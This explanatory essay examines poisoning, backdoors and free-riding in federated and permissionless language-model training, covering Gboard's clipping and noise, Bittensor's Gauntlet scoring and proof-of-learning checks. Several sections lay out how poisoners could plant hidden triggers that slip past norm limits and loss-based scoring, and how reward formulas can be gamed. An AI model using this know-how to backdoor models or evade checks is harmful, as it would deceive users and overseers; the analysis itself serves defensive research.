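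Each round combines updates from at least 6,500 phones. After contributing, a phone must wait two to six days before contributing again. Each phone clips its update to a maximum length, which was 5 for the British English model. Google set this limit near the median update length, so clipping shortens about half of the updates even when every phone is honest. The server then adds random noise. Google does all this to protect privacy, but clipping and noise also limit what a malicious phone can do. Two of the models also used secure aggregation, which made training noticeably slower.

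Google's papers don't say whether anyone has ever tried to attack the training from a phone. There is also little evidence from institutions. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mentions federations of hospitals and banks, but these train models that outline tumours or detect payment fraud, not large language models. Jiang and colleagues say research on federated large language models is mainly about whether such training is feasible. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues found that 12 of 16 surveys of federated security and privacy left out practical matters such as real-world applications. It is unclear whether any institution has recorded an attack on a jointly tuned large language model.

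### The case that the threat is overstated

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that researchers have been defending against unrealistic attackers. Earlier studies of attacks on overall accuracy typically assumed that 20 to 50% of participants were malicious. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be about 250 million phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum share of compromised clients at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for update poisoning. Update poisoning is harder because the attacker has to break into each phone, avoid Google's abuse checks and keep up with changes to the training code. They point out that anyone with that much control over phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

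They simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 participants, with 25 or 50 in each round, on handwritten characters, photographs and shopping records. According to the paper's introduction, plain averaging at the realistic shares lost up to 2 percentage points of accuracy to data poisoning and up to 10 to update poisoning. The results section gives about 5 and 2 points for the handwritten characters. With a simple limit on the length of updates, the loss was below one point even when 1% of participants were malicious. This limit did about as well as MultiKrum and the trimmed mean, which take more computation. But in a much longer run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious participants, the length limit lost up to 5% while the other two rules lost nothing.

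Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the good results of plain averaging to how the server samples participants. If 0.01% of the population is malicious and each round samples 50 participants, only one round in 200 includes an attacker. This explanation doesn't apply to Gboard, where a round of 6,500 phones would include 0.65 attackers on average, and nearly half of all rounds would have at least one. If 0.1% were malicious, almost every round would include an attacker. Because a single unclipped update can overwhelm the average, Gboard has to rely on clipping.

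### What the percentages mean in numbers

| Federation | 20% malicious | 0.1% malicious | 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hospitals | 2 | Less than one | Less than one |
| 830,000 phones (Portugal) | 166,000 | 830 | 83 |
| 1 million phones | 200,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 16.6 million phones (Brazil) | 3.3 million | 16,600 | 1,660 |
| 1 billion phones | 200 million | 1 million | 100,000 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could buy phones for about $25 each. At that price, 20% of a billion phones would cost $5 billion, which supports their argument that such a large share is unrealistic. But an attacker doesn't need a share of all Gboard phones, because Google trains its models by language and country. In Portugal, 1% of the phones, ten times the largest share they consider realistic, would cost about $208,000. The attacker would still have to modify the phones and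 get them past Google's checks, but a government or a large criminal group could probably afford it.

An attacker's phones could also take part more often than ordinary ones. In one Japanese training run that Daly and colleagues describe, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular times. If 0.1% of the available phones were malicious and the attacker kept them plugged in until all of them had contributed, those phones would make up 0.42% of the contributors.

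In a federation of ten hospitals, a single malicious member is 10% of the total, so even one attacker is a large share. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue instead that contracts, professional IT departments and the risk of prosecution make update poisoning by institutions very unlikely. They therefore tested only data poisoning by the institutions' customers, which had no effect in a federation of 50 members.

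This is a good reason to worry less about outside hackers and open sabotage. It applies less to a hospital that unknowingly trains on poisoned text, or to a member that quietly skips its share of the training, since the others would struggle to prove a breach of contract. Even one or two malicious members can do a lot of damage. In the experiments on harmful answers, two of ten were enough to remove most of Llama's refusals.

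### Norm limits against backdoors

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so their results provide little evidence about backdoors. In an appendix, they acknowledge that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, even though the same technique barely affects overall accuracy.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested whether limiting the norm, or length, of each update would stop a backdoor. They simulated 3,383 people who each held about 100 handwritten digits, with 30 people in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. With one attacker in every round, equivalent to a malicious share of 3.3%, a limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest participants' updates were shorter than 2, so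 the limit left them unchanged. A limit of 5 failed on its own but helped when the server also added a little noise. The attack became less effective when fewer than 1% of participants were malicious.

The limit was less effective on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment and added a test on Reddit comments. In that test, three backdoors still worked about 60 to 70% of the time with a limit of 10. A tighter limit might have worked better. The right value depends on the model and the data, so the limits of 3 and 10 are not directly comparable.

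A larger benchmark also found norm clipping ineffective against backdoors when many participants are malicious. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on image classifiers. In the setting closest to federated averaging, four of 20 participants were malicious. On handwritten digits, when all participants had similar data, backdoors and other targeted attacks succeeded 91.0% of the time with clipping and 90.9% without it. Clipping helped much more against attacks on overall accuracy, raising accuracy under such attacks from 62.4% to 77.9% on average across all the digit tests.

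Zhang and colleagues criticise Shejwalkar and colleagues for testing only update poisoning by small groups. This isn't quite fair, because the earlier study also tested data poisoning, and attackers made up as much as 10% of participants. But the two studies don't really contradict each other, because they tested different attacks at different scales. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that a norm limit protects accuracy when 1% of participants are malicious, while Zhang and colleagues found that it doesn't stop backdoors when 20% are.

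Attackers have also learned to work within a limit on update size. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that repeatedly shrink the update during training so that it never exceeds the limit. Other attacks they describe change only weights that honest participants rarely touch, so that the backdoor lasts, or spread small coordinated changes over many rounds. Simple backdoors often did better than these in the benchmark, partly because the elaborate ones need careful tuning. Sun and colleagues had already warned that an attacker who can act in several rounds might find better strategies than the ones they tested.

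### How clipping and noise bound one participant's influence

Clipping to length $C$ stops any one of $n$ participants from moving the average by more than $C/n$, which for the British English keyboard model is 5/6,500, or about 0.0008 per round. Google sets the noise with a multiplier $z$, which was 7. In any given direction, the noise on the average then has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{zC}{n} = \frac{7 \times 5}{6{,}500} \approx 0.0054$$

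The noise is therefore seven times the largest change that one phone can make. In an English model that Daly and colleagues describe, the waiting period also kept any phone from taking part more than eight times in 5,000 rounds. With the same limit of 5, a phone's total effect would be at most 0.006, about the same as the noise in a single round.

A group of attackers has far more influence. If 0.1% of participants are malicious, an average round includes 6.5 attackers, who can together move the model by 0.005, slightly less than the noise. But if they push in the same direction every round, their changes add up, while random noise partly cancels. After 100 rounds, they could move the model by 0.5, whereas independent noise would add up to only about 0.054. Google's method uses noise that cancels even more over time, which keeps the model accurate but also helps attackers who persist over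 many rounds. Honest updates would counteract most such changes, but probably not one that affects only a rare phrase.

Clipping and noise together give differential privacy, a formal guarantee that the finished model would have been nearly as likely without any one participant. For any set of possible models $S$,

$$P(\text{model in } S \text{ with the phone}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{model in } S \text{ without it}) + \delta$$

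A small $\varepsilon$ means that the participant has little influence, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. A small $\varepsilon$ also limits poisoning, because a backdoored model can't be much more likely with the attacker than without. But the limit is loose at Google's settings. Xu and colleagues report an $\varepsilon$ of 9.01 for the British English model that helps correct typing, which makes $e^{\varepsilon}$ about 8,200. Under the guarantee alone, one phone could raise the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to 82%. The guarantee is even weaker for a group of phones. The direct calculation from the clipping limit gives a better idea of what an attacker could do.

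This protection reduces accuracy little in a large federation. When Google replaced its US English model with a private one, users picked the suggested word 0.39% less often, while the share of correct suggestions rose by 0.11%. Xu and colleagues also found that 500 phones per round with a noise multiplier of 0.54 produced about as good a model as 6,500 phones with a multiplier of 7. Both add about the same amount of noise to the average update, but the larger rounds give much more privacy.

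Ten hospitals could not use the same settings, because with a multiplier of 7 and a limit of 5, the noise on their average would be 3.5 instead of 0.0054, enough to drown out what they learned. Less noise would hide less of an attacker's influence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found this trade-off when they tested clipping and noise against their backdoor. The attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round, and settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

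### Secure aggregation and proofs of bounded norm

Clipping stops an attacker only if someone enforces it. In Xu and colleagues' published algorithm, each phone clips its own update, and a modified phone could skip this step. A server that sees every update can clip them again. But with secure aggregation, if nine participants send 1 and one sends -19, the server sees only the sum, -10, so it can't clip the -19, calculate a median or run Krum.

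Secure aggregation alone doesn't limit the size of an update. It uses whole numbers that wrap around after a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock. Google makes the range large enough to hold the sum of all honest updates. If ten participants each send a number between -2 and 2, the sum can take 41 values, from -20 to 20. A dishonest participant can submit any of these values and shift the sum by up to 20 instead of 2. In a round with thousands of phones, one phone could have as much influence as all the others combined.

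Sun and colleagues suggest closing this gap with range proofs, which show that a hidden number lies within certain limits. Each participant first sends the server a cryptographic commitment to its update, which hides the update from the server and prevents the participant from changing it. The participant then proves that the squares of the hidden numbers add up to at most $C^2$, without revealing anything else about them. The server rejects any update that lacks a valid proof.

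The server also has to check that the update each participant submits is the one its proof covers. Some kinds of commitment let the server combine all the participants' commitments into a single commitment to the sum, which it can check against the result of secure aggregation. In the example with a limit of 2, the attacker couldn't produce a valid proof for -19. The most harmful number it could send is -2, which would make the average 0.7, the same as if the server had clipped the update itself.

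Such proofs can take a lot of computation for large updates. A common method writes each number in binary and proves that every digit is 0 or 1. At 16 digits per number, each phone training the smallest Gboard model would have to prove this for 38 million digits in each round. Adapters don't necessarily make this easier, because a rank-16 adapter on 128 large matrices has seven times as many numbers as that model. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described efficient proofs as an active area of research.

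Even a proof that takes little computation would restore only part of what the server loses. It limits the length of an update but not its direction, so a participant that trains on harmful answers can pass if its update has a normal length. A free-rider that returns the model unchanged always passes, because its update has length zero. Rules that compare participants need more than a proof of length. Guerraoui and Gupta (2024), in *Robust and Private Federated Learning on LLMs*, describe ways to combine privacy noise with robust averaging, but consider it an open question whether these work for large language models.

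### Moving the training off the phone

Google has since changed its system in a way that avoids part of this conflict. In the version that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data instead of training the model themselves. Protected hardware in Google's data centres decrypts the data only for programs that Google has published in advance. Google cannot read the data as long as the hardware is secure, but Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation of hardware has known weaknesses.

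A malicious phone can no longer write its own update or skip the clipping, because the server now computes and clips the updates. It can still upload false data. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that up to ten times as many phones could do this as could carry out update poisoning, but that each would do less harm. Phones can no longer free-ride by skipping the training, because the server does it.

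The new system also removes the advantage of phones that are always plugged in. For the Japanese model, it collected data from 17.8 million phones and used each equally often. Because phones participate evenly, the system needs less noise for the same privacy. An English model needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, compared with 9.54 under the old system. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model with a third of the previous model's privacy budget had no measurable effect on typing speed.

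The published programs could in principle also compare the updates computed from each phone's data and discard suspicious ones. Secure aggregation prevents this comparison. Daly and colleagues use the system for privacy and don't report any tests against poisoning. They have trained models of up to 10 million parameters and expect that much larger ones may need graphics processors and faster communication between the protected machines.

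## Open training runs that pay strangers for updates

Google's new system no longer lets phones compute their own updates, but permissionless runs let strangers compute them with whatever hardware and code they like. These participants contribute computing power and need no data of their own, because the training text is public and the system assigns each participant a part of it.

Training on public text removes some of the difficulties of private federations. An update based on public text exposes no private data, so participants upload their updates where anyone can read them, and secure aggregation would serve no purpose. Honest updates should also resemble one another more than updates from hospitals with different patients, because all the text comes from one source. In theory, robust aggregation works best under these conditions.

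Payment gives participants a new reason to free-ride. The public can often download the finished model without joining the run, so people join to earn money, and they profit most if they get paid without doing the training. The best-documented paid runs took place on Bittensor, a blockchain with its own cryptocurrency, TAO. According to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a page on the network's education site, top participants could earn up to 28 TAO a day. At $294 per TAO, the price given in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), that is about $8,200.

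Bittensor consists of subnets, each paying for one kind of work. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, explain that 41% of new tokens go to the people who do the work, 41% to the validators who score it and 18% to the subnet's creator. Validators put up their own tokens as a stake, and a larger stake gives their scores more influence.

In an earlier experiment on Bittensor, each participant trained a whole language model alone, and whoever trained the best one received the entire reward. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) reports that this rule encouraged participants to hoard their models. In joint training, the system has to divide the reward among many people who work on the same model.

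### How Gauntlet scores an update

Lidin and colleagues designed a system called Gauntlet that evaluates an update by its effect on the model, without repeating the training. Participants may therefore change the training code, tune its settings or use more text than the system assigned them.

A validator first runs some quick checks. An update must arrive within a short window at the end of the round and have the right format. The participant must also send two numbers from each block of its model's weights, and the validator compares them with its own copy. In every round, Gauntlet moves each weight up or down by the same step, $\alpha$, so the average difference between the two copies, divided by $\alpha$, roughly estimates how many rounds behind the participant is. The participant fails if the result is above 3. A participant can pass this check without training, as long as it keeps applying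 the other participants' updates to its copy.

The main test measures how much an update improves the model:

$$\text{LossScore}(\Delta, D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

Here $L(\theta, D)$ is the loss, or prediction error, of the common model $\theta$ on a sample of text $D$, $\Delta$ is the update, and $\beta$ is a small step size. If the loss on some random text is 2.500, an update that lowers it to 2.497 scores 0.003, and one that raises it to 2.510 scores -0.010.

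Since all updates are public, a participant could get a good score by copying someone else's. The validator therefore tests each update on both the text it assigned to that participant and random text. Training on a text usually lowers the loss on that text more than on others, so an honest participant might score 0.005 on its assigned text and 0.003 on random text. A copier would score about 0.003 on both, because the original participant trained on different assigned text.

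Gauntlet records only which of the two scores is higher, and keeps a running average:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{score on assigned text} - \text{score on random text}\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the average $\mu$ changes. It rises well above 0 for an honest participant but stays near 0 for a copier, because the copier's comparisons come out positive about as often as negative. Each failed quick check multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24% of its earlier value.

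The validator also ranks the updates by their scores on random text. These scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a participant that keeps using the same method, but the order within a round is more consistent. Gauntlet therefore treats each round as a match and rates the participants with OpenSkill, which resembles the rating system in chess but allows more than two players. A participant's final score is its rating multiplied by $\mu$, so a copier with an excellent rating can still end up with a score near 0.

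### From scores to pay

Gauntlet turns the final scores $s$ into shares of the reward by subtracting the lowest score and squaring:

$$\text{share}_p = \frac{(s_p - s_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (s_k - s_{\min})^2}$$

Squaring the scores is meant to discourage participants from splitting their hardware among several identities. Suppose the lowest score is 0 and two participants each score 10, so each earns half the reward. If one of them splits into ten identities that score 1 each, the ten together earn 10/110 of the reward, or about 9%. Without squaring, they would still earn half.

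This works only if splitting lowers the scores. A participant with two identities could train a single update on both assigned texts and submit it under both names. Each copy would probably pass the comparison with random text, since Gauntlet does not use the size of the difference. If both identities scored 10, together they would earn two thirds of the reward against the same rival. Lidin and colleagues assigned texts to prevent duplicate submissions, but their simulations did not include this case.

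Subtracting the lowest score may create another loophole. Suppose a weak participant scores 4 and two others score 10 and 0. The weak participant earns 16/116, or 14%. Scores can be negative, because $\mu$ is negative when updates do better on random text than on assigned text. If the weak participant registers a second identity and deliberately makes it score -10, the published formula subtracts -10 from every score. The weak participant's share then rises to 196/696, or 28%, even though the participant at 0 now gets paid as well.

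Everyone who scores above the minimum gets paid, but the common model includes only the 15 updates from the highest-scoring participants, weighted equally.

### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Learn Bittensor gives a round length of 84 seconds, so the run would take about 19 days. In each round the validators scored five participants.

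The table compares the result with two other models of similar size. The first was trained centrally on the same collection of web text. The second, published earlier, used the same compression method (DeMo) for its updates but was trained on different text. The tests cover everyday situations (HellaSwag), physical common sense (PIQA) and school science (ARC-Easy).

| Model | Training text (billion tokens) | HellaSwag (%) | PIQA (%) | ARC-Easy (%) |
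|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissionless run | 100–200 (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| Central training | 120 | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| DeMo | 100 | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

The permissionless model did about as well as the centrally trained one after the same number of rounds. It may have used up to two thirds more text, but the exact amount is unknown because participants decide how much they process and validators receive only their updates. Its loss fell faster than the central model's in the first half of the run, which Lidin and colleagues see as a sign that payment encouraged participants to process more text or improve their methods.

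They also simulated three honest participants: a normal one, one that trained on twice as much text, and one that had missed three rounds. The ratings soon separated them.

### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run that also used Gauntlet. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates. The system combined at most 20 updates per round, and at least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run.

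The table gives results for the base model, before its developers tuned it for chat. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and WinoGrande tests common sense. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience were also trained over the internet, but only with approved participants. The other two were trained in data centres.

| Model | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) | WinoGrande (%) |
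|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 | 1.1 | 67.1 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 | 1.4 | 65.5 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 | 2 | 65.6 | 84.3 | 80.4 |
| Consilience | 40 | 1.2 | 24.2 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 | 1 | 32.7 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

The lead on MMLU comes from a short final training phase on 14.2 billion tokens of selected text, about a quarter of it instructions. Before that phase, Covenant-72B scored 62.5%, three points below both data-centre models. Both of those models are also old. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is somewhat old-fashioned for 2026.

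The comparison shows that any cheating that took place did not ruin the model. It can't show how much any cheating harmed the model, because the models compared differ in size, training text and training methods, and nobody trained a second Covenant-72B with only honest participants.

Neither report says how many participants cheated. The first appendix to the Covenant-72B report says that Gauntlet filters out updates that look poor or dishonest, such as suspected copies, but not how many. It does report that an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and that the system used 16.9 of them. The difference of 7.5 doesn't measure cheating, because the limit of 20 updates used per round would have excluded at least 4.4 on average even if everyone had been honest, and some of the other exclusions were probably due to late or faulty uploads.

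### Gaps in the scoring

In the Gauntlet paper, Lidin and colleagues admit two weaknesses. A participant may do harm that never shows up in the scores. A participant with a good record can also send one very harmful update, which enters the model before that participant's score falls.

The smaller run shows how easily the second could happen. Its validators scored five participants per round and combined 15 updates, so at least ten entered the model without a loss test in that round. The validators accepted these based on their senders' earlier work.

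According to Learn Bittensor, someone disrupted the entire subnet one Christmas Day by sending updates containing very large numbers. The developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem and strengthened their defences.

In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the system scaled every update to the same length before averaging, so that none could dominate the average. Covenant-72B scales updates relative to the median length. If 16 updates have length 1 and another has length 100, the long one shrinks to about 1 and makes up about 6% of the average. Like other norm limits, this scaling restricts how far a participant can push the model, but the participant can still choose the direction.

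The smaller run also used only the sign of each number in the average, so every weight moved by the same amount. This prevents huge steps but can amplify small malicious changes. Suppose 14 honest updates together push a weight up by 0.01, and one malicious update pushes it down by 0.02. The weight then moves down by a full step, as if all 15 updates had pushed it down. This matters most for weights that honest participants barely change, such as those for rare words. A backdoor also lasted longest in such weights in the keyboard experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

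According to Learn Bittensor, AI training can tolerate only 5 to 7.5% dishonest participants, compared with 49% for Bitcoin. It cites no experiment for that range, though one participant in 15, or 6.7%, falls within it. Robust rules for combining updates can in theory work even if almost half the participants are dishonest. Lidin and colleagues did not use the more sophisticated rules because many of them take a lot of computation or slow training down.

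### Copying and coasting

Learn Bittensor describes two kinds of free-riding on the subnet. Some participants copied others' updates from the public storage. Others worked hard until they had a high score, then switched off their machines and relied on their reputation to keep earning. Learn Bittensor reports that validators penalise copying heavily and monitor performance continuously, but gives no figures for either problem.

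Gauntlet should quickly catch a participant that switches off completely. The 15 participants whose updates enter the model undergo the quick checks in every round, and each missing update lowers $\mu$ by a quarter. Gauntlet takes longer to catch a participant that stops training but keeps submitting copied updates on time. Suppose there are 25 participants, so that each gets a loss test once every five rounds on average, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. After the participant starts copying, $\mu$ falls by half in about seven tests, or 35 rounds. At 84 seconds per round, its score would take about 50 minutes to halve. Its pay would decline over that time, to roughly a quarter of the original amount if the lowest score is 0.

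A copier could also take a good update and train it further on a small part of its assigned text. Only the sign of the comparison counts, so even a slight advantage on the assigned text would raise $\mu$ if it were consistent. Noise in the loss scores would make this harder, and the copier would have to finish before the submission window closed. Neither report tests for this.

Participants found similar tricks on another Bittensor subnet, where they compete to produce the best model. Some trained on the test data and others submitted copies of the leading entries, according to *From Exploits to Excellence*, an article on TAO Daily, a site that covers the network. After the operators began to detect identical entries, copiers submitted cloned work again under slightly different accounts.

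### Validators that copy each other

Bittensor also pays validators, and some of them free-ride. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the foundation behind the network, reports that some validators copied other validators' scores without evaluating anyone. They earned as much as the honest validators, and sometimes more.

Copying other validators' scores pays well because Bittensor rewards agreement. Each validator scores the participants by dividing its points among them. For each participant, the network takes the stake-weighted median of these points and ignores anything a validator gave above it. The rest counts towards the validator's own pay.

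Suppose three honest validators with equal stakes divide 100 points between two participants. Their splits are 40–60, 50–50 and 60–40, so the median is 50 for each participant. The first and third validators get credit for only 90 points, because the network ignores the 10 points each gave above the median. The second gets credit for all 100, and so does a copier that submits the median. Honest validators disagree a little by chance, so none of them will always match the median, but a copier that can see their scores can match it every time. Learn Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a guide last updated in August 2026, says that many large copiers used this method and earned more per token staked than any single honest validator.

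The remedy is a procedure called commit-reveal. Validators submit their scores in a concealed form, and the network makes them readable only after a delay. A validator can't change its scores after seeing anyone else's. During the delay, a copier has only old scores to copy. If the participants' performance has changed since those were submitted, the old scores will be far from the new median and the copier will lose money.

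Opentensor simulated this using about two days of real scores from 30 subnets, adding a copier with 5% of the stake. On 20 subnets, a delay between 1.2 and 22.8 hours made the copier earn less per token than the median validator. No delay in that range worked on the other ten.

Even on the first 20 subnets, copying could still be worthwhile. A validator that doesn't want to evaluate anyone can lend its stake to an honest validator, which keeps 18% of the earnings as a fee. Such a validator does better by copying unless copying earns less than 82% of what the median validator earns. No delay reduced copiers' earnings that far on any of the 30 subnets, and according to the working paper, such copiers will probably remain.

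Longer delays also mean that the network takes longer to recognise good newcomers and may remove them before it does. *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), a companion paper, proposes an additional measure called liquid alpha, which adjusts how quickly a validator's pay responds to new scores. In a simulation where one participant's performance changed by a large amount, liquid alpha cut the copier's income by about a quarter at first. When the change was small, it cut the income by only 6%, and from the eighth round on it helped the copier.

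Learn Bittensor's guide says that commit-reveal makes copying impossible, but it also says that nothing can prevent copying if the rankings hardly change. Gauntlet may be close to this case because it rates participants over many rounds to keep its scores stable, so scores from an hour ago are probably a good guide to current ones.

### Who controls the scores, and who reports on them

Copying would matter less if many validators shared control of the model. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, only the validator with the largest stake provided the saved copies of the model and the list of 15 participants whose updates would be combined, which gave it much of the power of a central server. *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report by Covenant AI, the company that ran the 72B training, describes a similar arrangement. The validator sometimes ran out of memory or became unstable in other ways, which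 could leave participants out of sync with the shared model.

Lui and Sun examined stakes across all 64 Bittensor subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In over half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together form a majority. Workers' pay correlated only weakly with a measure of quality (0.1 to 0.3), and more strongly with how many tokens they had staked (0.5 to 0.8). These figures describe Bittensor as a whole and do not test Gauntlet. Lui and Sun also work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI.

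Most of the other evidence comes from people with a stake in the network. Gauntlet's developers published the paper that evaluates it, and one of them, Jacob Steeves, is a co-founder of Bittensor. Covenant AI built its business on attracting participants and customers. These groups know the most about the attacks they faced, but they have reason to emphasise the ones they stopped.

In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused Steeves of retaining control over a supposedly decentralised network, as The Block reported. TAO fell by 15% before partly recovering. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, the subnet had replaced joint training with a contest for the fastest training code after the 72B run ended. After the split, Steeves rebuilt the subnet with a new mechanism, which TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* describes enthusiastically.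 The published results for Gauntlet are therefore weak evidence of how the subnet now operates.

### What the benchmark scores can't reveal

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, which is good evidence that its training did not fail. But the score is not evidence against a backdoor, which would change the answers only if a question happened to contain the trigger. The developers tested the chat version on 13 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. None of these measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, treats groups of people equally or leaks private text.

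Gauntlet's own tests have the same limitation. The validator measures the loss on samples of ordinary training text, which would hardly ever contain an attacker's trigger. A poisoner could train properly on its assigned text and add some examples that teach a hidden behaviour. The update would still lower the loss on random text, and lower it more on the assigned text, so it could pass both comparisons. The poisoned examples would take some computing time, but the poisoner could compensate with more hardware.

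If one of 17 participants poisoned half its examples, it would poison about 3% of the text in a round. In experiments by Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2% was enough for a backdoor to work over 70% of the time when every participant held some of the poison. But they fine-tuned existing models, and a backdoor planted early in a trillion-token run might fade. A participant can avoid this by staying until the end and poisoning every round.

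The payment system would help fund such an attack, because an attacker whose updates score well earns tokens for them, while someone who wants to poison a phone keyboard has to buy phones and gets nothing back. The hardware for Covenant-72B was expensive enough to keep out casual attackers, but an attacker could recover part of that cost in tokens.

The public record of updates could help investigators trace a backdoor after training. If someone found the backdoor's trigger and the updates were still in storage, investigators could reapply them one round at a time and look for the participant that planted it. Secure aggregation would make this impossible.

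### Screening participants at the door

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an open run that sets limits on participants before they join. The run trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, using 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Its loss stayed close to that of a centralized run.

Agora splits the model into seven stages, and each machine holds only one. Contributors can join only the middle stages, while the operator runs the first and last. Nobody but the operator ever has the complete model, so contributors can't get a free copy by joining the run.

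A central service decides who may join. It can require a minimum amount of memory and a fast enough connection, and it verifies each participant's identity so it can exclude cheats later. It also checks that the machine runs unmodified training software. Admitted machines receive a short-lived signed credential, and the operator can remove a participant by refusing to renew it. Other machines check the credential themselves before exchanging data.

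Gauntlet lets participants run whatever code they like and pays them for results. Agora relies on everyone running the same code, which should prevent a participant from making up numbers or copying someone else's. But the participant owns the machine, so they can try to make altered software look like the original.

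## Checking that the work was done: recomputation, attestation and proofs

Agora's software check is meant to ensure that participants do the prescribed training, while Gauntlet's loss scores measure whether an update improves the model. An update can pass either test and fail the other. A copied update may improve the model although the copier did no training. A hospital with biased records can carry out every training step correctly and still bias the model.

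Recomputation, trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs all check whether a participant did the training correctly. They can catch free-riders and participants that make up their updates instead of training, but not a poisoner that trains correctly on poisoned data.

### Repeating part of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that participants keep a log while they train. The log contains the model's weights at regular intervals, say every ten steps, and a list of the examples used in each step. To check ten steps, a verifier loads the weights saved at the start, repeats the steps on the same examples and compares the result with the next saved weights.

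Repeating all of the training would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier repeats only the stretches in which the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues chose these because honest training tends to change the weights gradually, while a faked log is likely to contain sudden large changes. If one pass through the data takes 1,000 steps and the verifier checks five stretches of ten steps each, it repeats 5% of the work.

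Storing the log is a problem for large models. Ten such passes produce 1,000 sets of weights, which take up 28 terabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters at 32 bits each. For an adapter with 16.8 million parameters, 1,000 sets take up only 67 gigabytes.

The verifier can't expect an exact match, because graphics processors introduce small differences even when two people run the same code. It has to accept any result within some tolerance, and a cheat can exploit this. Suppose ten honest steps move a weight by 0.10 and hardware noise changes the result by up to 0.01. A tolerance of 0.01 leaves little room for cheating, but at 0.10 the verifier would accept an unchanged weight from a participant that did no training.

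Most of the same researchers later showed that their method was insecure. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) produced fake logs that passed verification and took less computation than training. Their attacks exploited the tolerance and the fact that the verifier checks only selected steps. A cheat who knows the selection rule can influence which steps the verifier repeats. The researchers conclude that such a check can't be proven secure without a better theory of deep learning, including how noise affects it.

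The attackers in that study had a finished model and wanted to claim they had trained it. The closest equivalent in a federation is a free-rider that resubmits the last change to the shared model and fabricates a log for it.

Even a secure log would show only that a participant spent the computing time. A participant with no data of its own could train properly on invented records and produce a valid log. This matters less in an open run on public text, where participants are supposed to contribute only computing time.

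*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* describes a design for such a run on Bittensor. A validator picks a participant at random, repeats part of its work and checks that the two sets of results point in nearly the same direction. Participants don't know when a validator is watching. If validators watch one participant in 20 in each period, a participant that always cheats has a 5% chance of being watched in any one period, but a 79% chance of being watched at least once in 30 periods. Participants can't improve the training method, which Gauntlet allows them to do, because the validator would no longer get the same results.

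### Two workers and a referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a tolerance. Two or more workers do the same training job, and the client accepts their results if they match exactly. If the results differ, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the training.

Suppose the job takes 1,024 steps. Both workers start from the same weights but end with different ones, so there must be a step that they began with identical weights and finished with different ones. In an older method that Verde builds on, the referee finds such a step by repeatedly halving the range. It first compares the workers' weights after step 512. If they match, the disagreement began later, so it then checks step 768. If they differ, it checks step 256. Since 1,024 is $2^{10}$, ten comparisons always narrow the search to a single step.

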